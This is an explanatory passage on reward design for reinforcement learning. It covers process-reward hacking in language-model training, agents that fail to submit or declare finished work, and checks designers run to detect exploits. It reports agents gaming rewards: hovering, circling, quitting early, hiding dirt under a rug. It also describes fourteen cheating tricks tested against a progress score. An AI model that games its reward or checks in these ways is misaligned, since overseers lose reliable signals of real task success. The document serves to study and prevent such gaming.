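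### Removing the step rewards from the total

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two methods that preserve the optimal policy. The simpler one subtracts the average step reward of the response from every step. If F_t is the process reward for step t and F̄ is the average over all n steps, the new reward is F_t − F̄. The new rewards add up to

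(F₁ + F₂ + … + F_n) − nF̄ = 0,

because nF̄ is the sum of the original rewards. The return for the whole response is therefore the answer reward alone. The calculation requires γ = 1, since discounting would give the steps different weights.

For example, suppose four steps earn 1, 1, −1 and 1. Subtracting their average of 0.5 gives new rewards of 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, which total zero. If a fifth step earns 1, the average rises to 0.6, and the new total is still zero. The bad step has the only negative reward in both cases, but the training algorithm can use this only if it credits steps separately. An algorithm that scores only the response's total would give it zero in both cases.

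The second method compares each response with the best process return available from the same point. It raises a correct response's total if that total would fall below a certain level and lowers a wrong response's total to just under that level, so a wrong response can never outrank a correct one.

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on an existing dataset of about 84,000 responses to 5,750 questions, roughly 15 per question. Each step has a label of 1 or −1, and a correct answer earns 1. For each question, they found the responses with the highest return, including ties, and counted an error for each correct response outside that group and each wrong response in it.

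| Reward | Correct, ranked first | Correct, ranked lower (error) | Wrong, ranked first (error) | Wrong, ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original process reward | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Average subtracted | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |
| Second method | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |

The 44.8% includes correct responses that lost to a longer correct response, which leads to padding but not to wrong answers. More worrying, about three in ten of the responses ranked first were wrong (3.2 out of 10.6).

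Delta's 13.5% may also look worse than it is. If the process and answer rewards have equal weight, a correct response with a good first step has a return of 2, while a wrong response has a return of at most 1. A wrong response can then rank first only if no correct response to that question begins with a good step. Only 0.6% of responses were correct but ranked lower, so correct responses with a bad first step must be rare. Most of the 13.5% therefore probably comes from questions for which the dataset has no correct response.

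Forbes and colleagues analysed the incentives in a dataset and did not train a model with these rewards. The zeros in the table therefore show that the rewards favour the right responses, but not that a model would learn to produce them.

The next table compares the remedies on the response with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. It excludes the reward for the answer, and Clip uses η = 0.8.

| Rule | Four steps | Ten more steps scoring 0.9 | Ten more steps scoring 0.3 | First step only |
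|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| Clip | −0.4 | −0.4 | −5.4 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average subtracted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the plain sum of step rewards encourages a model to add unnecessary steps. Clipping the step rewards or taking their minimum favours stopping after the first step, so both methods need a reward for the answer that is large enough to outweigh this.

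### Agents that have to submit their work

A language model working as an agent on a computer has to do the task and then declare it finished. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) trained agents on long tasks such as turning six months of messy sales records into a clean database. An agent passed only if it submitted its work and a strict checker accepted it.

The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than average. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and the agent learns nothing. In groups of eight attempts, all eight fail 66% of the time if the agent's success rate is 5%, and 92% of the time if it is 1%.

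Hu and colleagues therefore also reward partial progress. They generate each task by constructing the correct result first and then corrupting the input files, so a program can compare the agent's files with the known result after every turn and compute a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. Each part of the work has a weight, and no part earns more credit than the parts it depends on, so a correct summary based on a wrong table earns nothing.

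The shaping reward for each turn is 0.25 times the change in the progress score. Since the score starts at 0 and there is no discounting, the total for an attempt is

R = 1 (if the work passes) + 0.25 × Φ(final state).

Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential, which potential-based shaping would set to zero. If it were zero, every failed attempt would again have a total of zero, and failures could not be compared. On one of the database tasks, none of the 192 attempts passed, but the progress scores differed within each of the 24 groups of eight attempts.

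An agent that completes the work but doesn't submit it gets a reward of 0.25, and one that submits it gets 1.25. In one group, one agent built a complete database but never submitted it, two others submitted incomplete work, and five ran out of space for text. The progress score stops changing once the work is finished, so an agent gains nothing by delaying submission.

Keeping the final potential does change the objective, though. No failed attempt can score higher than a successful one, but an agent that fails more often can have a higher average. Suppose agent A succeeds with probability p₁ and almost finishes whenever it fails. Agent B succeeds more often, with probability p₂, but achieves nothing when it fails. A's expected return is close to p₁ + 0.25 and B's is 1.25p₂, so the reward can favour A only if

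p₂ − p₁ < 0.25(1 − p₁)/1.25.

The right-hand side is at most 0.2. If A succeeds half the time, the reward can favour A over B even when B succeeds up to 60% of the time. The gap can matter more on very hard tasks. An agent that always completes the work but never submits it averages 0.25, while an agent that succeeds 15% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.19. The first agent could still gain 1 per attempt by learning to submit.

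The progress score also has to be hard to game. Before accepting a task, Hu and colleagues try 14 ways of cheating, such as submitting empty files, copying the input or looking up hidden answers. Each one must score zero with both the strict checker and the progress program. The two programs share no code, so a bug in one doesn't carry over to the other. The progress score must rise as a correct solution advances and fall when the agent destroys completed work. These checks cover only tricks that someone thought to test, and an agent may find others during training.

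To see how much the shaping mattered, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model in several ways. Its average score on 18 test tasks was 0.25 both before training and after training with the pass reward alone, and 0.29 after training with the progress reward. Another version received the progress score itself on every turn, instead of the change in that score. It also averaged 0.29, but its attempts were longer and more of them ran out of space before submitting. Rewarding a model for being in a good state would be expected to prolong its attempts in this way. However, this version also credited each turn only with its own immediate reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

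### A robot agent that kept checking its work

*CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small vision-language model trained to control a simulated robot arm by writing code. The agent looks at camera images, moves objects and then calls a finish command, with at most 60 calls to the model per episode. The return for solving the task differs from the return for declaring it solved.

| Outcome | Return |
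|---|---|
| Solved and declared | 1 |
| Solved, not declared | 0.25 |
| Not solved, budget used up | −0.1 |
| Not solved, but declared | −0.3 |
| Other failures | 0 |

Once the scene is solved, every further request reduces the reward by 0.005 and every physical action by 0.008, up to a total of 0.45. Without this penalty, the share of episodes that the agent solved but did not declare solved had risen to about 20%. During training, the program also ends an episode if the scene has stayed solved for 15 requests.

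Training went well for the first 300 rounds. In tests on starting positions it had not seen, the agent solved 73.8% of tasks, up from 55.4% before reinforcement learning, and declared success in 67.5%. In a separate series of tests on saved versions of the agent, actual success held at about 65% after about round 340, while declared success fell from about 60% to 44%. The agent kept measuring and photographing scenes it had already solved until it ran out of requests. On a different robot benchmark, the version from round 400 called the finish command in only 13 to 15 of 250 episodes.

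The agent accumulates no reward while it checks, even though this looks like hovering. It gets 1 if it declares success as soon as the scene is solved, but only about 0.18 (0.25 − 0.075) if it just looks around for 15 more requests.

An agent could have reason to check its work when it is unsure, since a false declaration of success returns −0.3. Suppose the agent believes with probability p that the scene is solved. Ignoring the small penalties, declaring success returns 1.3p − 0.3 on average and letting the budget run out returns 0.35p − 0.1, so declaring is better if p is above about 0.21. An extra check lowers the return by only 0.005. It can turn a return of −0.3 into 1 if it reveals a mistake that the agent can fix, so it is worthwhile if the chance of this is above about 0.4%. A careful agent might reasonably check several times, but it should still declare success before it runs out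 of requests.

Fan and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a weak training signal. Their critic uses the simulator's true state to predict whether the agent will solve the task, and each request gets credit for how much it changes that prediction. In a solved scene, the prediction is already close to 1, and calling the finish command can't raise it. Only the final return and the small penalties favour stopping. They add that declared success declined slowly instead of suddenly because an undeclared success still earns 0.25 and the penalties are capped.

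The formulas give the agent only a weak signal about when to stop. The last request is credited with the return minus the critic's prediction, which is about 1 − 1 = 0 for a declared success and 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for an undeclared one. This penalty falls mainly on the last few checks. A request 15 steps earlier, when the agent should have finished, gets only about a fifth of it. Training also compares the returns of four attempts from the same starting position, but this comparison gives every request in an attempt the same credit, including the grasps that solved the task. If all four attempts end without a declaration, their returns are nearly equal and the comparison provides little information about when to stop.

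Another experiment supports the view that small errors in credit can affect whether an agent finishes. The critic normally compares the situation before and after a request as if no time had passed. Without this correction, requests that only looked at the scene received 19.6% of the immediate credit instead of 0.95%. The share of test episodes that reached the request limit rose from 28.3% to 42.5%, and declared success was 10.4 points lower, although returns were the same.

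The agent learned to quit when the researchers replaced the critic with a predictor of success that used the language model's internal state and did not account for the charges. Failing agents then found that stopping without calling the finish command returned 0 instead of −0.1 or −0.3. By round 128, the agent gave up almost immediately in nearly every episode and solved nothing. Two other variants had the same returns but kept the original critic, and their agents did not develop this habit, so the returns alone don't explain it.

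Fan and colleagues suggest a separate training target for the decision to finish, for example by training the critic to predict declared success. An agent that solves 65% of tasks and declares success on 44% declares it in about 68% of the scenes it solves. A critic trained this way would predict about 0.68 in a solved scene, so calling the finish command would earn a credit of about 0.32 instead of roughly zero. If the agent declared success less often, the credit would grow and counteract the drift. They have not reported a training run with this change.

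## How to test whether an agent can profit by not finishing

The robot agent that Fan and colleagues trained kept checking its work even though declaring success had a higher return. Many other agents failed to finish because not finishing earned more. The first problem requires better training and the second requires a different reward, but they look the same in the agent's behaviour. To tell them apart, a designer can calculate what each kind of behaviour earns before training, then compare the agent's return with those figures.

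### Listing every way an episode can end

An agent can gain by ending an episode early or by prolonging it, so the designer first lists every event that can end an episode. The charging robot's episodes might end when it docks, when it hits a wall, when someone presses the stop button, or when the training program moves it back to the start. For each ending, the designer notes the reward on the last step and whether the program counts the rewards that would have followed.

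*Gymnasium* (2024) describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning that signals true endings (terminations) separately from time-limit cut-offs (truncations). The older OpenAI Gym did not clearly separate the two, so code written for it may treat every time limit as a true ending.

Mislabelling a truncation as a termination can change an agent's behaviour by itself. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes agents that an expert could halt with an emergency stop. When the program treated the stop as a termination, being stopped meant losing all later rewards. The agents learned to avoid stops above all else, and their success rate collapsed, even though the added reward was always zero. The paper therefore treats a stop as a truncation.

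When a step penalty makes ending the episode early attractive, training can get stuck on that behaviour. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this for a simulated pendulum whose episode ends when it leaves a permitted region. Leaving immediately is a local optimum, so any small change to the behaviour lowers the return.

### Ranking hand-written policies

Next, the designer writes a few simple policies and calculates the return of each. Suppose the charging robot starts ten moves from the dock, γ = 0.99, and the task itself ends after 100 steps. Docking earns 20. Driving into the wall behind the starting point loses 10 and ends the episode. As guidance, the designer adds 1 for every move towards the dock and 0.5 for every step that ends beside it.

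| Policy | Faulty reward | Without the bonus beside the dock | Potential in place of both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock at once | 28.3 | 27.8 | 28.3 |
| Wait beside the dock, dock on the last step | 44.1 | 16.4 | 17.4 |
| Wait beside the dock until time runs out | 36.5 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| Step forward and back near the start | 31.9 | 31.9 | 10.0 |
| Drive into the wall at once | −10.0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |

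Under the faulty reward, docking at once ranks fourth. Removing the bonus beside the dock stops the hovering, but circling then ranks first, so the designer has to repeat the full comparison after every repair. In the last column, the potential −distance, set to zero whenever an episode ends, replaces both bonuses, and docking at once ranks first. Docking at once returns 28.3 under both the faulty reward and the final repair, so a designer who calculated only that return would not have found the fault.

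The ranking depends on the discount factor. In the last column, docking at once beats docking late by 10.9. At γ = 0.999 the lead shrinks to 1.7, and without discounting the two tie, so the designer would also need a step penalty within the range calculated earlier. If docking can fail, the designer needs to run each policy many times and average the results.

A list of five policies can also miss the worst exploit. Under the faulty reward, a robot that shuttles between the last two squares collects both bonuses, and it earns a return of 57.5 if it docks on the last step. In a task this small, a program can compute the best policy exactly. In larger tasks, the designer should at least try combinations of the tricks that score well.

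### Comparing the ranking with a person's

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) includes a comparison of this kind among its eight sanity checks. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, illustrate it with a car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for a crash. Crashing halfway returns 3 and staying parked returns 0, although anyone would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine published self-driving rewards that allowed the comparison gave crashing a higher return than staying parked.

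Another check is to calculate how high the crash rate can get before waiting returns more than trying. One published reward gives 1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. Ignoring the step penalty, driving returns more than staying put if the car crashes in fewer than one crossing in eleven. Knox converts such break-even rates into kilometres per collision and compares them with the records of human drivers, including drunk teenagers. In the repaired reward for the charging robot, trying to dock returns more than waiting unless more than two attempts in three end in a crash. To lower that limit to one attempt in ten, the designer has to raise the crash penalty from 10 to 180.

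The remaining checks are for unsafe shaping, loopholes an agent could learn, missing or redundant terms, design by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the task. The researchers reviewed 19 driving papers, 13 of which used shaping. They examined eight of those 13 closely, and none explicitly separated the shaping reward from the task reward or used a recognized method for preserving the best policy. In a survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Knox warns that this can fit a reward to one learning algorithm, so that it works worse with another.

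*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way to validate driving rewards, and considers it impractical to check by hand for every unintended incentive because driving is so complex. Comparing the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked is still easy, because it takes only two trajectories.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a score. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, and the score measures how well the returns agree with that ranking, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for perfect agreement. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the score raised by 41% their success rate at picking rewards that led to good policies.

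However, a reward can score fairly well and still make the one error that matters, which is ranking another policy above finishing. Suppose a person ranks the five policies in the order of the table, with circling tied with waiting until time runs out. The faulty reward then scores 0.32, the half-repaired one 0.53 and the final one 1. A reward that gets only one pair wrong, by ranking waiting above docking, would score about 0.74. The designer should therefore check separately that finishing comes first.

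### Warning signs during training

During training, the designer needs to measure completion independently of the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately, and gives the example of a drone that earns a coverage reward by hovering near users while its battery drains. Knox likewise recommends plotting the return with and without shaping. These measurements, together with episode length and time spent near the success threshold, distinguish the usual failures.

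| Likely problem | Completion | Return | Episode length | Steps near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | Low | Rises | Near the time limit | Many, in long stretches |
| Circling | Low | Rises | Near the time limit | Few, or in short repeated visits |
| Finishing late | High | Rises above that of prompt finishing | Near the time limit | Many |
| Early quitting | Low | Rises towards the return for failing at once | Short | Few |
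| Slow learning | Low | Barely changes | Often near the time limit | Few, with no trend |

Breaking down the return by reward component helps to show why an agent doesn't finish. A hovering agent gets most of its return from a reward for its position, while a circling agent gets most of it from a reward for progress. An agent that quits early gets a higher return because it incurs fewer step penalties.

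Plotting the return of the hand-written finishing policy on the same graph shows whether the problem is the reward or the training. Under the faulty reward, a robot earns 36.5 by hovering and 28.3 by docking at once, so the designer has to change the reward. Under the repaired reward, hovering earns 10, which is less than docking earns, so a robot that still hovers has failed to learn the better policy. The returns for both policies must use the discount factor from training.

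Episode length is misleading unless the success rate is measured too. Jena and colleagues found that agents with always-positive rewards ran to the time limit in every environment. In GoToDoor, a grid world where an episode can end in more than one way, agents with always-negative rewards had shorter episodes than agents whose reward could take either sign, but they completed the task less often.

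If there is a progress score, the designer can also check how often failed attempts score high on it. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) measured this "high-progress failure rate" on attempts by partly trained web agents. It found that a progress score based on the website's actual state predicted success much better than scores based on surface features or a language model's judgement.

### Rewards that a language model writes and repairs

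Wang and colleagues automated part of this diagnosis. A language model wrote a reward function, and an agent trained with it for 500 episodes. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeeded, the program warned that the agent might be farming. If the average reward was below 0.1 and fewer than 10% succeeded, it warned that the guidance might be too weak. The model then received its own code, the measurements and the warnings, and revised the reward. This process repeated until 95% of episodes succeeded, for at most three rounds. A new agent then trained for 3,000 episodes.

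The researchers found two common kinds of mistake. In "reward flooding", rewards given on every step outweigh the reward for the task, as with the agent that walked in circles to collect 0.02 per forward step. In the other kind, the model is wrong about how the environment works, for example by treating the command to turn left as a move. Guidance that was too weak was less common.

One first draft of a reward function for DoorKey-8×8 included a reward of 0.01 for every step the agent held the key. At γ = 0.99, holding the key forever gives a discounted return of 1, as much as reaching the goal. The agent trained on this draft in a trial run succeeded in 29% of episodes. The next version removed the reward for holding the key and reached 67%, and the final version reached 99% after full training.

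The table shows average success rates over ten runs for that task and two other grid worlds.

| Task | No shaping | First draft | After repair | Designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

These gains do not come mainly from the automatic warnings. When the model received only the measurements, success fell to 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. A fixed list of common mistakes, without warnings about the current reward, brought it back to 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter comparison, the researchers gave three language models the same list and full instructions before the first draft. Repair then changed average success by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points across six model-task combinations, and no difference was statistically significant after correction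 for multiple tests. A designer may get much of the benefit by listing known mistakes in the first prompt.

The farming warning also raised false alarms. In a small test with three runs per setting, removing the warning increased success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. An agent can have a high return and little success because it has collected useful milestones but not yet learned the last step. In simulated running tasks, the warning appeared every time because those tasks have no success signal and the program recorded a success rate of zero. The model responded by deleting useful parts of the reward.

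### Limiting the exploit directly

When a test reveals an exploit, the designer can limit that behaviour instead of rebalancing the whole reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. A sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty. The robot can raise this count by carrying dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or by covering it with a rug.

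Before training, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt, delivered nothing, and got an average sensor reading of 24.0. The other cleaned as intended, delivered 3.6 units, and got 23.9. The sensor reward therefore did not favor cleaning over covering the dirt, and an agent trained on it for 500 episodes covered two patches and delivered nothing.

Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each covered patch and 1 for any dirt the robot still holds when the episode ends. Every patch that stops looking dirty has been delivered, covered or left in the robot's grip, so

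improvement in the reading = deliveries + cost.

If a program could keep the cost of every episode at or below K, deliveries would be at least the improvement minus K. With K = 0, every improvement would be a real delivery, though a robot that did nothing would also satisfy the limit. The limit is hard to enforce because a program can block the cover action but can't detect that the robot has kept some dirt until the last step, when there is no action left to block.

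Osei derived this hard limit but instead trained the robot with a fixed penalty of 2 for each unit of cost. The trained robot covered nothing and delivered two units. Osei describes the policy as free of abandoned dirt, but the reported cost was 1, so the robot was still holding a third unit at the end.

Discounting may explain this. Picking up dirt earns 1 immediately, while the penalty for keeping it comes on the last step. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 or more steps away is worth less than 1, so picking up dirt and never delivering it is worth more than leaving it on the floor. Demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, also helped the penalty work. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the agent without the penalty.

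### What a passed test cannot show

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the task reward and the training reward, this means that some policies π and π′ satisfy

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In one example, a person wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. Rewarding a robot only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding it for both the attic and the bedroom prevents this, because cleaning one room then never earns more than cleaning two.

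A reward can rank every policy on a designer's list correctly and still be hackable. Suppose the true values are 20 for docking, 0 for waiting and −180 for crashing, and the reward matches them except that a crash gets only −10. Docking still ranks first and crashing last. But a robot that docks three times in four and crashes otherwise has an expected reward of 12.5, which is better than waiting, while its true expected value is −30.

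Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable. If the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. Restricting the agent to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem. A designer therefore can't rule out hacking by inspection without proving that the rewards are equivalent, as with correctly implemented potential-based shaping. For a finite list of policies, non-equivalent rewards can be unhackable, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies. But a test on such a list covers only those policies, just as Hu and colleagues' 14 ways of cheating cover only the tricks that someone thought of.

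A reward can be hackable without training ever finding the hack. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts good policies with a low training reward, which an agent is unlikely to find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that depends only on whether the best policy under the training reward does worse at the real task than a chosen reference policy. A designer could use the hand-written finishing policy as the reference.

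An agent that finishes the task early in training may stop finishing it later. In some of the experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the training reward and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. The designer therefore has to keep checking whether the agent finishes for as long as training continues.

A simulator adds another source of error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, if the set of policies is large enough, two models of an environment will almost always rank some policies differently, even with the same reward. A robot that gains nothing by hovering in simulation may therefore gain by it in reality, for example if real docking attempts fail more often. The designer should repeat the comparison with failure rates measured on the real machine.
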